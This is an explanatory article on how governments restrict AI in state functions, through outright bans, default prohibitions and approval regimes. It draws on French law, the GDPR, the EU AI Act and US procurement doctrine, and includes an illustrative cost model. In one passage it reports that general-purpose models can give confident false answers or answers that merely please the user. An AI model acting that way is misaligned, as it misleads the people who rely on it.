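# Banning AI from State Functions or Approving It Case by Case

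## What exclusion rules and approval regimes are

Public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift benefit claims, allocate university places, transcribe court hearings and look for wanted people in crowds. Governments limit this use mainly by banning AI from a task or by allowing a use only after someone has checked it against set conditions. Legislators have written both kinds of rule since the 1970s, when the subject was still called "automated processing", and many statutes contain both.

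A state function is a task performed with public authority, such as judging, policing, deciding benefits, teaching in public schools, making law or using force. For example, an office performs a state function when it decides whether a family receives housing benefit. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the French institution that protects users of public services, gives two reasons for special care when algorithms are used in such decisions: the algorithms apply the law itself, and the family cannot take its claim to another provider.

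An exclusion rule bars AI from a role or practice in advance, however good a particular system is. If the law forbids software to withdraw a family's housing benefit, the ban applies even to software proven to make fewer mistakes than the staff. An approval regime allows a particular AI use only after a named body finds that it meets set conditions. The office that handles housing benefits might be allowed to use software to flag doubtful claims once a data protection authority has read and accepted its impact assessment, a written study of whom the system may harm and how the office will limit the harm. The authority would want evidence about the software before accepting the assessment.

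### Five degrees of strictness

Most real rules fall somewhere between a flat ban and free use. From the strictest to the loosest, they are:

1. An absolute ban, which has no exceptions. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AI in Chinese courts may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances.
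2. A ban with listed exceptions. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, bars police from live facial recognition (matching faces on camera against a watchlist as people pass) in public spaces, with exceptions that the National Law Review summarises as serious crimes, missing persons and imminent threats.
3. A default prohibition, which holds until an authority lifts it for a stated use. A German agency may issue a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion or judgement, according to section 35a of the administrative procedure act in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*.
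4. Permission on conditions. Since 2018 French agencies may leave many individual decisions entirely to an algorithm if they tell the person concerned, keep control of the processing, provide human intervention on appeal and use no sensitive data.
5. Permission with reporting only. California's Government AI Inventory Law, one of the statutes in WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, has the state list its systems without making an agency wait for anyone's consent.

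A default prohibition and an approval regime can look alike, because both require an agency to get permission before it uses AI. They differ in how free the decision-maker is to refuse. In an approval regime, the approving body applies conditions, and an agency that meets them can expect approval. A legislature that has set a default prohibition doesn't have to respond to an agency's request, and the ban remains in force if it doesn't.

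Silence had the opposite effect in an early French approval regime. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of the 1978 data protection act, required ministries and local authorities to obtain a reasoned opinion from a new independent commission before processing personal data by computer, unless a statute had to authorise the processing. If the commission sent no opinion within two months, a period its president could extend once, the opinion counted as favourable. If it objected, the authority could go ahead only under a decree that had the assent of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser.

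Conditional permission is also a wider class than approval, since a legislature can set conditions and let the agency judge whether it meets them. Two versions of a New York bill on automated decisions by state agencies show how few words separate the types. A draft on LegiPlex barred agencies from using such systems for public benefits, or for anything else that materially affects people's rights or welfare, unless the use was "specifically authorized in law". The later version published by the New York State Senate let an agency use the system if it was subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review". Both clauses have the form "no agency shall, unless", but only the legislature could satisfy the draft's condition, while an agency could satisfy the later one by itself. The later clause does not require an outside body to confirm first that the review is meaningful.

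### What the rule attaches to

A rule's strictness determines how hard it is to get an exception. Its scope depends on whether its drafters define it by role, practice, technique or degree of automation. The scoring system used by the French family allowance funds can serve as a test for all four. According to the Defender of Rights, the funds give beneficiaries a "risk score" that influences whom they inspect for error and fraud.

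A rule attached to a role protects an office that a human holds. Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025) summarizes Italy's 2025 AI law as reserving to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, every assessment of fact and every ruling. Such a rule does not apply to the allowance funds' score, because no judge is involved. In the courtroom it covers every kind of software, including kinds that nobody has built yet, which is why the Chinese court could write its ban without regard to technical progress. But it covers only the act of judging. In the same opinions, the Supreme People's Court tells courts to support AI that reviews evidence, retrieves similar cases and helps to generate legal documents. Software may therefore do much of the preparation for a Chinese case, so long as the judge makes the decision.

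The EU AI Act bans certain practices outright, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the Act bans uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a general-purpose system can fall under a ban as easily as a purpose-built one. Whether a fraud score counts as social scoring depends on what the fund rates and what happens to people with bad scores. Most systems that qualify for an exception to a ban are classed as high-risk under the Act, so they are lawful but subject to set duties.

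France's Constitutional Council has limited the use of one technique, self-learning algorithms, in administrative decisions. Challengers to the 2018 law that opened these decisions to algorithms objected that a self-learning system may revise the rules it applies, leaving the agency unable to know the grounds for its own decision. The Council upheld the law, but its decision, reproduced by Lexing (2018), requires the agency to be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and in intelligible form, how the processing worked in their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of an administrative decision. This rule would bar the allowance funds from letting such a model settle cases alone. It would not bar a fixed points table that treated single parents just as harshly, and, on the Council's wording,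 it might not bar a model that engineers train on past cases, freeze and then submit for the agency's sign-off.

The most common type of exclusion rule in Europe depends on the degree of automation and forbids decisions made without a human. Its scope therefore depends on what counts as a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered that question in a case about a German company that calculated credit scores and passed them to banks. The court held that calculating the score is itself a decision where it plays a determining role in whether the bank lends. If the court had treated the score as mere preparation, the rule would have bound neither the company, which would have made no decision, nor the bank, whose decision would not have been fully automated. The Defender of Rights points out that the same question now arises for the allowance funds' risk scores, even though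 inspectors follow them up. Adding an official who weighs the case properly takes a system outside this type of rule, but does not exempt it from a ban on a practice.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The French act of 1978 contained the first well-known rule of this kind. A Senate committee had warned against bringing automated processes into matters "where nuance, not to say delicacy, is often required". Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions of that sort, it barred such processing only as the *sole* basis. The word "sole" makes the second rule a limit on full automation rather than an exclusion. A judge could not rest a ruling on the computer's profile even in part, while a benefits office could if something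 else also supported the decision.

The act's wording is narrower than the ban on fully automated decisions in public services that later accounts, including the Defender of Rights's, often describe. It covers only appraisals of conduct that draw on a profile, though it is stricter for courts. Article 31 added a default prohibition on storing computer data that revealed a person's race, opinions or union membership without that person's express agreement. The government could make exceptions in the public interest by decree, on the commission's proposal or with its assent. Private firms only had to file a declaration and could start processing data as soon as they had the receipt. The Sénat's text thus contained most of the five degrees before the debate about AI began.

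Few countries copied Article 2 until the EU took it up in its 1995 data protection directive. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces Article 15 of the directive back to the French act. The European Commission's first draft, of 1990, closely followed the French sentence on administrative and private decisions but had no equivalent of the sentence on courts. As adopted, Article 15(1) required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects that was based solely on automated processing of data "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of that person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The Commission argued that people should have a part in decisions that matter to them, and that officials may give too much weight to a computer result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character",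 a problem researchers now call automation bias.

Article 15 was weaker than it looked. Bygrave notes that it created a right but did not itself prohibit automated decisions, so a state could comply by letting people object and allowing the decision wherever nobody did. Norway, which is outside the EU, took this approach, while Belgium chose a prohibition. The directive also allowed automated decisions in connection with a contract, or under a law that safeguarded the person's interests. The right applied only if all of its conditions were met, which led Bygrave to compare it to a house of cards. It was unclear, for example, whether an automated refusal of a pension based on income and assets "evaluated" the applicant in the required sense.

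Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), removed that doubt, at least on its face. It covers a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", with legal or similarly significant effects, and no longer requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects. It is still worded as a right, though the Court of Justice has since read it as a prohibition in principle. It also added an exception for the person's explicit consent to the existing ones for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

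For governments, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most, because a state that wants to automate can pass the law that permits it. Article 22 therefore works as a default prohibition on public authorities, which the state can lift by law. France used the exception in 2018. The government argued in its impact study that an outright ban hindered efficient mass decisions, and that people did not need human intervention to protect them when a computer calculated their income tax. The Constitutional Council accepted the change partly because of its conditions. Under one of them, an agency may not rely on an algorithm alone if secrecy rules prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works. France did not open court decisions to automation in the same way. *Amendement No CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which the rapporteur, Paula Forteza, carried in committee that April, restated the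 old rule on judicial decisions in modern terms, and that rule still applies where a court assesses a person's behaviour.

### Who makes the rules and who can undo them

A legislature can bind every agency beneath it, and only another statute can release them. How soon that happens varies widely. France's limit on automated administrative decisions lasted 40 years. New York's governor signed the act on automated decisions in December 2024 and, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, signed amendments to it on 14 February 2025. Rules made above the national level are harder for any one country to change. No EU member state can repeal Article 22 of the GDPR by itself. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom replaced its own version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

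Some court-made rules are much harder to change than others. The French Parliament cannot lift the Constitutional Council's limit on self-revising algorithms by ordinary statute, only by constitutional amendment, unless the Council itself changes its position. In China, a court banned AI judges as a matter of judicial policy, which it can rewrite without the legislature's approval. So far the court's leadership has kept the ban. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must stay in an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

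US federal agencies receive their conditions for high-impact AI in a budget office memorandum. Like an executive order, a memorandum is quick to issue, and the next administration can withdraw it just as quickly. A city council can bind its own police and offices by ordinance, but a later council can repeal the ordinance, and a state or national legislature can often override it.

Buyers and suppliers also make rules, though theirs have the narrowest reach. An agency that buys a system can write limits on its use into the contract, and they last until the contract ends or both sides agree to change it. A supplier can forbid certain uses in its usage policy, which it can usually change on its own. It can also give up those limits at the start by accepting an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the product for any legal purpose.

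## Choosing between a ban and case-by-case approval

A legislature that wants to limit AI in its agencies can write the limits into law in advance or leave the decision until someone proposes a particular system. Traffic law involves the same choice, since it can set a limit of 90 kilometres an hour or forbid driving at an unreasonable speed. Lawyers call the first a rule, because the lawmaker fixes its content before anyone drives, and the second a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable for a particular road, driver and day.

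### The cost of writing a rule and of applying a standard

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic analysis of this choice. A rule typically costs more to create, because the lawmaker has to find out in advance which conduct to forbid, while a standard costs more to use, because people have to predict what it will require and a court then has to decide. The lawmaker pays for drafting once, but the cost of applying the law recurs with every case, so a carefully drafted rule costs less overall if thousands of similar cases will arise. If cases are few and unlike one another, a standard is cheaper, because much of the work of drafting a rule would go into situations that never occur. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

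An exclusion rule is a rule in Kaplow's sense. An approval regime is closer to a standard, since a condition such as "adequate mitigation of risk" means little until the approving body applies it to a proposal. Unlike a court applying a standard, however, the approving body decides before the agency acts. The agency therefore doesn't have to guess whether its system is allowed, and the public may be spared a harmful system that a court would have stopped only years later. But somebody must review every proposal, including the harmless ones, while a court reviews only the disputes brought to it.

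For AI, the relevant number is how many systems agencies propose, because one model may settle 100,000 claims and need only one review until someone changes it. Suppose hundreds of courts want to transcribe their hearings with similar software. Separate reviews would repeat the same work, so a general rule would take less work, whether it banned transcription software or permitted it on fixed conditions. Kaplow's analysis helps a lawmaker decide whether to settle a question in advance, but not which way to settle it. Software that predicts which children are at risk of abuse is better suited to individual review, because it depends heavily on local records and on what social workers do with its output.

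A one-line ban can also take more work than it appears to. "No AI may decide a benefit claim" takes a minute to write, but if drafters skip the investigation, the ban will later stop harmless software or miss the harmful kind.

### A worked example

Drafting and review usually cost much less than wrong decisions. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year, and its officials get 8% of them wrong. A good AI system gets 4% wrong and a bad one 20%, and nobody can be sure beforehand which kind a supplier is offering. Each error costs €2,000, counting both the harm to the claimant and the cost of correcting it. AI saves €30 of staff time per case. A system runs for two years before the agency learns how well it works.

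A good system avoids 4,000 errors a year, worth €8m, and saves €3m in staff time, so the agency gains €22m over two years. A bad system adds 12,000 errors a year, which cost €24m, and saves the same €3m, so the agency loses €42m over two years. Under a ban, the agency neither gains nor loses. If a share *p* of approved systems is bad, the average approved system yields 22(1 − *p*) − 42*p* million euros. Approval is therefore better than a ban on average only if *p* is below 22/64, or about 34%.

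| Assumption | Gain from a good system | Loss from a bad system | Approval beats a ban if the bad share is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €22m | €42m | 34% |
| Good system errs in 1% of cases | €34m | €42m | 45% |
| Agency withdraws a bad system after six months | €22m | €10.5m | 68% |
| Loss a hundred times larger | €22m | €4,200m | 0.5% |

Even if the best systems never erred, the threshold would rise only to 47.5%, because the bad systems would be as bad as before. Catching a bad system after six months would raise it far more. Better AI strengthens the case for approval mainly if it also makes bad systems rarer or less harmful.

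The threshold applies to systems that have passed review, so the choice depends heavily on how well the reviewer screens out bad ones. Suppose 100 agencies each propose a system and half of the systems are bad. A reviewer who passes all the good systems and stops 35 of the 50 bad ones approves 65, of which 23% are bad, and the public gains €470m. If the reviewer still passes all the good systems but stops only 15 bad ones, 85 are approved, of which 41% are bad, and the public loses €370m. A legislature that cannot fund a competent reviewer may therefore do better with a ban, even if it prefers case-by-case approval in principle.

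The number of cases also matters. An office with 1,000 cases a year would gain €220,000 from a good system over the two years, so a €250,000 review would lose money even if the system were good.

The €2,000 figure is an average, so it doesn't distinguish an overpaid claimant from an evicted one or show whether the errors repeatedly fall on the same group. An agency that counts only its own costs will set the figure too low, making a bad system look less harmful than it is. Agencies under budget pressure also distort the calculation by giving the €30 saving more weight than the errors.

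### Reasons that expire when AI improves

Many arguments for a ban depend on the claim that AI makes more mistakes than officials or treats some groups worse. Either claim may be true today, but neither supports a ban once a system does better than the staff it would replace.

Defenders of automated administration insist on that comparison. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* begins with the record of human administrators, whose errors and biases come from individual psychology and from the way groups decide. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the argument more fully in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), which discusses a 2020 article by Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago. Huq found no convincing justification for a legal right to a human decision. He concluded that AI tools often produce fewer wrong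 results in total than most human decision-makers, with exceptions such as one-of-a-kind cases. Models do learn bias from records of biased human decisions. But engineers can in principle correct a model mathematically, while prejudice in a workforce is hard to remove, so on this view the right response to a flawed system is to build a better one.

Critics doubt that the correction works in practice. AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* argues that harm persists even when agencies follow the best available methods, and cites Amsterdam's failed attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm. The case shows that careful work can fail, but it is weaker evidence for a ban, because Amsterdam found the problem in a pilot and dropped the system, as should happen under a working approval regime.

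Coglianese has since warned, in *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* in The Regulatory Review, that general-purpose models can give confident answers that are false or that merely please the user, while US administrative law requires reasoned expertise from agencies. Evidence that a specialised model predicts well therefore gives little reason to expect a chatbot to do the same job well, so the comparison has to concern the actual system and task.

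A ban justified only by AI's errors or bias should specify what evidence would end it. Otherwise, it will keep forcing people to accept worse decisions after that justification no longer holds.

### Reasons that may outlast better AI

Other arguments concern who may rightly exercise public power. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that algorithms should not make certain decisions, "regardless of technical capability". This "Non-Delegable Core" covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercion, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement in context. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) that due process depends on intelligible communication between persons, which software cannot replace. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracies need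 officials capable of moral judgement, both to carry out the legislature's laws and to look after the long-term stability of state and society. AI could serve one of these purposes while damaging the other. For example, software might apply a new benefit rule perfectly while nobody notices that the rule is ruining the families it was meant to help.

Huq's replies weaken part of this argument. A claimant whom an overworked official assesses in a few minutes may feel more humiliated than one who deals with a machine, and what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation. States also make many decisions without giving reasons, such as police stops and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. These are good answers to the claim that people need a human decision to feel respected, but weaker answers to the claim that choices between competing values belong to people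 who are accountable to the public. Huq accepts that machines may do worse at fundamental value choices, so the two sides nearly agree on those, though for different reasons. Legitimacy is therefore a strong reason to keep AI from making law or judging a person's conduct, but a weak reason to keep it from calculating a pension.

Another argument about legitimacy would weaken, but not disappear, if software improved. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) argues that agencies hold delegated power because they are expert and adaptable, and that they undermine their claim to it when they automate those qualities away. If software became more expert than the staff, the objection about expertise would lapse, but the one about adaptability would remain wherever only the supplier understood the software and could change it.

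Ministers can be held accountable for the state's use of AI if they can find out what went wrong and change it. Nobody can dismiss a computer program or cross-examine it about its motives, but that is not a permanent reason for a ban, because ministers already answer for thousands of decisions they have never read. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer commenting on a US court ruling about an agency's use of AI, offers a practical test in *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*. He writes that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may be unsuitable for a task if the agency has no practicable way to tell whether its output is accurate. Some tasks will fail that test for a long time. If the state detains people because software predicts that they would offend, for example, it never learns which of them would have stayed out of trouble. Where an agency can check a sample of results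 against the truth, accountability is a reason to set conditions on the use of AI rather than ban it.

Irreversible harm is harder to classify. A wrongful deportation may be beyond repair whether an official or a program ordered it, and a more accurate program would order fewer. So irreversibility alone doesn't favour human decisions, but it does raise the loss from a bad system. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, approval beats a ban only if fewer than about one in 200 approved systems is bad. Few reviewers could show that their approvals are that reliable. They can't find out by trial, because each failed trial does permanent damage, and a single flaw can affect every office that uses the program before anyone notices. This reason for a ban could expire in theory, but only if approving bodies had a kind of proof they rarely have.

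Concentration of power is the only reason on this list that gets stronger as AI improves. A government that runs on human staff needs their cooperation. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, tax inspectors can decline to harass an opponent, and clerks can talk to a journalist. Most never do, but a ruler has to allow for the possibility. Replacing them with software weakens this limit on the ruler's power, and more capable software weakens it further. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* applies this concern to the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in 2025. It argues that Musk's plans for AI would do more to consolidate power than to benefit the public, but that a different administration could put the technology to good use.

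Refusal by staff is a weak check on a government. Fully staffed bureaucracies have carried out atrocities, and officials sometimes obstruct the lawful orders of an elected government. Refusal still matters for the army, the police, prosecutors and intelligence services, because the other checks on a government depend on those bodies to obey the law.

Case-by-case approval deals badly with this danger because each application, such as software for sorting police reports, will look harmless to a reviewer. In New Zealand, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026), in *Algorithmic Government*, call the cumulative result "post-democratic drift", in which real authority passes quietly from people to opaque systems while the formal institutions stay in place. They propose automating routine work such as document handling, but not substantive decisions. A ban on AI in particular roles, or a minimum number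 of human staff in a service, limits the total use of AI, which separate approvals cannot do.

### Inherently governmental functions

The United States already reserves some public work for officials, no matter how competent a contractor might be. Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026), part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, forbids agencies to contract out "inherently governmental functions". Its 20 examples include conducting criminal investigations, commanding military forces, adjudicating cases and setting agency policy. A marked-up text in Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025) shows that the 2025 rewrite of the rules on planning purchases kept this prohibition.

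The statutory definition of an "inherently governmental function" dates from 1998 and covers any function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014) explains that this includes work that requires discretion in applying federal authority or value judgements on the government's behalf. One type listed in the statute is anything that significantly affects the life, liberty or property of private persons. The definition excludes information-gathering, advice and routine internal services such as cafeterias.

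A 2011 policy letter from the White House budget office added two tests for reserving work for officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). The first reserves any exercise of sovereign power, no matter how little discretion it involves. The second reserves decisions that commit the government to one course among several, unless existing guidance limits the range of acceptable choices and officials approve or regularly oversee the result. The letter also covers "critical" functions, those an agency needs to control its own mission. An agency may contract these out only if it keeps enough trained staff of its own.

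Drafters of AI rules can borrow much from the regulation and the letter. The regulation pairs its list of reserved functions with 19 examples of support that contractors may generally provide. For example, a contractor may do the technical evaluation of bids, but only an official may award the contract. The regulation also requires the agency to determine in writing, before inviting bids, that none of the work is inherently governmental. The letter's requirement for in-house staff is especially suited to AI, because an agency that has lost its experts can't check an AI system or manage without it.

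In *Inherently Human Functions*, Landyn Rookard, a law professor at Loyola University New Orleans, urges Congress to go further and create a parallel category of work that agencies may not hand to algorithms. The category would be defined around lasting harm to people that is hard to remedy. Rookard argues that the political branches created the contracting doctrine because outsourcing threatened the government's independence, accountability and capacity, and that algorithms threaten the same things.

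However, the analogy fails in several places. The procurement bar applies to contracts, so it doesn't cover software that an agency builds and runs itself. It also guards against contractors serving their shareholders instead of the public, whereas the worry about AI in the police or the army is that it would serve whoever controls it too faithfully. The second of the 2011 tests also works poorly for AI, because an agency could write guidance detailed enough to leave a program no discretion on paper and then let the program decide everything.

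The exception for advice creates the widest gap. US Special Operations Command told bidders for one contract that AI might summarise their proposals and point out strengths, weaknesses and risks. It also told them that the government "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool", according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* This follows the doctrine exactly, but an official who reads only the summary may have little left to decide, and research on human oversight gives reason to worry that this happens often.

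Experience with the doctrine also shows how hard such a line is to apply. In 2019 the US health department was testing a neural network to help its buyers recognise inherently governmental functions. Route Fifty's *AI makes the call on inherently governmental functions* (2019) reported that, by the department's figures, 86% of the determinations were correct. Congress had asked for a single consistent definition a decade earlier, amid concern that the existing ones let contractors do officials' work. Courts offer limited help. The Congressional Research Service notes that the executive branch may still be able to contract out a function even if a judge declares it inherently governmental on constitutional grounds. Rookard concedes that the doctrine has often troubled the agencies that try to follow it. He would let the most affected groups help decide what the new category covers, and would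 give people directly harmed by an unlawful use a right to sue.

### The burden of proof

A ban can harm people too. In the worked example, banning a good system leaves 4,000 people a year with wrong decisions that the system would have got right. These people are hard to identify because nobody sues an agency for not buying software. Coglianese adds the people who wait years for a decision from an overloaded office. A ban also stops an agency from learning how a system would perform in service, unless the ban allows tests that don't affect real cases.

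The AI Now Institute objects to the purpose of these systems more than to their accuracy. Suppliers promise savings, and the institute says that agencies overwhelmingly use algorithms to reduce people's access to essentials such as healthcare and unemployment assistance. If so, a low error rate is little reassurance, because the agency may have given the system a bad goal. The institute wants local governments to avoid AI, above all in critical decisions about people's lives and livelihoods. Where they use it anyway, it asks for notice before the decision, a right to opt out and an appeal to a human reviewer. Its claim about how agencies use algorithms is a strong one, and it covers only the systems they have chosen to buy so far. The claim supports examining the purpose of each system more than it supports forbidding one that finds people who are missing out on benefits.

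The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) takes a position between a ban and case-by-case approval. It argues that too many US state leaders accept claims of public benefit at face value and plan how to introduce AI before asking whether to use it at all. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees in one survey said their agency had made an AI application available. The memo doesn't amount to a call for bans, since agencies can still decide to use AI, but it asks them to consider rejecting a system before staff, budgets and suppliers depend on it.

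Coglianese would also have agencies test, validate and audit a system and ask whether it is better, so in practice he defends a demanding form of approval. He and AI Now disagree mostly about who must produce the evidence and what should happen until someone does. A default ban leaves people with the officials' known error rate until somebody proves that the system does better, while a permissive regime exposes them to an unknown error rate until somebody proves that the system does worse. The permissive regime is hard to defend where the people affected are poor and have few means of gathering proof.

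### Questions for sorting a function

In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) sorts public-service tasks by how much they vary and whether an error could interfere with human rights. The tasks range from routine ones with reversible errors to varied ones that put rights at stake. The questions below cover considerations that this sorting leaves out. They are best asked in order, because an answer that points to excluding AI makes the later questions unnecessary.

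1. Would the public still have good reason to object if the system never made a mistake? If so, exclude AI from the role, and say which supporting tasks it may do.
2. Does the state now need the cooperation of many people to do this work, and would their refusal protect anyone? If so, exclude AI from command and from the use of force, or set a minimum number of human staff.
3. Can the agency find out, at a reasonable cost, whether the system's results are right? If it can't, prohibit the use until it can.
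4. Can someone undo a wrong decision before it does lasting damage? If not, allow the use only on proof strong enough for a threshold like the 0.5% in the table.
5. Is there a reviewer with the skill and money to keep the share of bad systems below the threshold? If not, a default prohibition is safer than an approval regime that exists on paper.
6. Will agencies propose many similar systems or a few different ones? For many similar ones, write general conditions once. For a few different ones, review each.

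## Writing an exclusion rule

A legislature that wants to keep AI out of some public work must word the rule so that it stops harmful uses and allows harmless ones. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has banned a list of practices since 2 February 2025, is an unusually detailed attempt. Each ban has several elements and applies only when all of them are present, so the best way to read one is to remove an element and see what becomes lawful.

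### The bans that bear on public authorities

The European Commission first proposed to ban subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live facial recognition by police. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts that the legislature went further after data protection bodies and campaign groups such as Access Now joined the debate. The list had eight entries before the EU amended the Act in 2026. The additions included bans on predicting crime from a person's profile, inferring sensitive traits from people's bodies and reading emotions in workplaces and schools. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the full wording of all eight in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*.

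The ban on social scoring covers both public bodies and private firms. It applies only if people are rated over a period of time and treated badly as a result. The bad treatment must also either occur in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. If a French family allowance fund rates claimants only on their claim records, and uses the score only to pick files for checking, it has a good argument that the ban doesn't apply. The argument would weaken if the fund added social media posts, or inspected single parents every few months merely because they were single parents.

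The fund could not avoid the ban by building the software in-house. Article 5 covers "putting into service" as well as selling and using. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) illustrate that term with almost the same case, an authority that develops its own fraud score for household allowances.

The ban on predicting crime depends on the word "solely". Police may not use AI to assess the risk that someone will commit an offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling that person or judging their personality. "Solely" refers here to the evidence used, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to automated decisions made without human involvement. An officer's review therefore doesn't make a banned score lawful, though adding another kind of evidence might.

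The Act expressly allows AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Many scores will fall between this and pure profiling. A police force might combine a man's age, address and personality test with one arrest from ten years ago, and argue that the arrest exempts the score from the ban. The European Commission also considers predictions about locations, companies and administrative offences to be outside the ban, so police may still use software to send patrols to the man's street.

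The drafters banned AI systems that use biometric data, such as the face, voice or gait, to infer a person's sexual orientation or sex life, religion or philosophical convictions, race, politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. The Commission would apply the ban even to a system that only claims to detect race from a voice, so a supplier can't avoid it by admitting that the product doesn't work. But the Commission does not count clothes and accessories as biometric data. Software that identifies Muslim women by their headscarves would therefore be outside this ban, though other laws may forbid it, while software that guesses religion from faces is banned even though it is probably less accurate. This gap exists because the drafters defined the ban by the type of data, although the harm comes from the inference.

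### Live facial recognition, element by element

The Act's term for live facial recognition, "real-time remote biometric identification", also covers recognition by voice, gait or typing rhythm. The Act bans only the *use* of such a system, and only in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. For each of these conditions, the table gives a case from the Commission's guidelines that falls outside the ban because it doesn't meet that condition.

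| Missing element | Example outside the ban | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A company sells a live system to a police force | Duties for high-risk AI systems |
| Remote identification | Passengers step up to a scanner that opens the metro gate | Data protection law |
| Real time | Police search a concert's footage afterwards for an offender | High-risk duties, with extra safeguards |
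| Publicly accessible space | Cameras identify people in a prison or at border control | High-risk duties |
| Law enforcement purpose | Officials seek a vulnerable missing person with no suspicion of crime | The GDPR |

Identification is "remote" if the people being identified take no active part in it. A sign announcing the cameras isn't enough to make them active participants, because they would have to step in front of a camera knowingly. Identification with a body camera is remote if an officer films a demonstration of hundreds of people without a particular target.

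The real-time element is the easiest to get around. Identification is real-time if it happens without "significant delay", which the Act does not define. The European Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Police can therefore wait until a demonstration has dispersed, then run the footage against a database under the looser rules for high-risk systems. One of the Act's stated reasons for the ban is that live identification may deter people from assembling, but a protester has much the same reason to stay at home if the police search the footage that evening. The Act's other reason, that live matches leave officers little time to check for mistakes, does justify treating live and delayed identification differently.

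Publicly accessible spaces include shops, stadiums and stations, whoever owns them and whether or not visitors need a ticket. Workplaces with entry controls and websites do not count. A building can contain both kinds of space, so the ban covers an airport's main hall but not its passport desks.

The law enforcement element depends on why someone runs the system, so the police can't avoid the ban by instructing a transport company to run the cameras. The ban doesn't cover a bank that looks for fraudsters on its own behalf.

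The restriction to "use" also matters because it lets a police force buy the software and install the cameras over the main square, leaving only a legal step before it can switch them on. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, confirms that this ban, unlike the others, does not cover sale or supply. Some US city bans prohibit departments from acquiring the technology as well as using it.

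### The exceptions and the steps for using them

Police may use live facial recognition for three purposes, and only where it is strictly necessary:

- They may search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons.
- They may try to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
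- They may locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed categories of crime, which range from murder and rape to sabotage and environmental crime. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Shoplifting is not on the list, so police may not look for a shoplifter this way even if a judge would agree to it.

None of these exceptions gives the police any power by itself. Article 5 requires several steps first:

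1. The member state passes a law that allows live facial recognition for some or all of the three purposes. The law must name the offences it covers and set rules for requests, supervision and reporting. It may be stricter than the Act.
2. The police complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes the purpose, the technology, the legal basis and the watchlist with its sources. A data protection assessment deals with risks from personal data, while this one covers all the rights at stake. The police remain responsible for it even if a contractor runs the system.
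3. The police register the system in an EU database.
4. For each use, a judge or an independent administrative authority gives binding permission in advance. The evidence must show that the use is necessary and proportionate and that the police have limited it in time, place and persons.
5. The police notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. These bodies report every year to the Commission.

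Even after all this, no one may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

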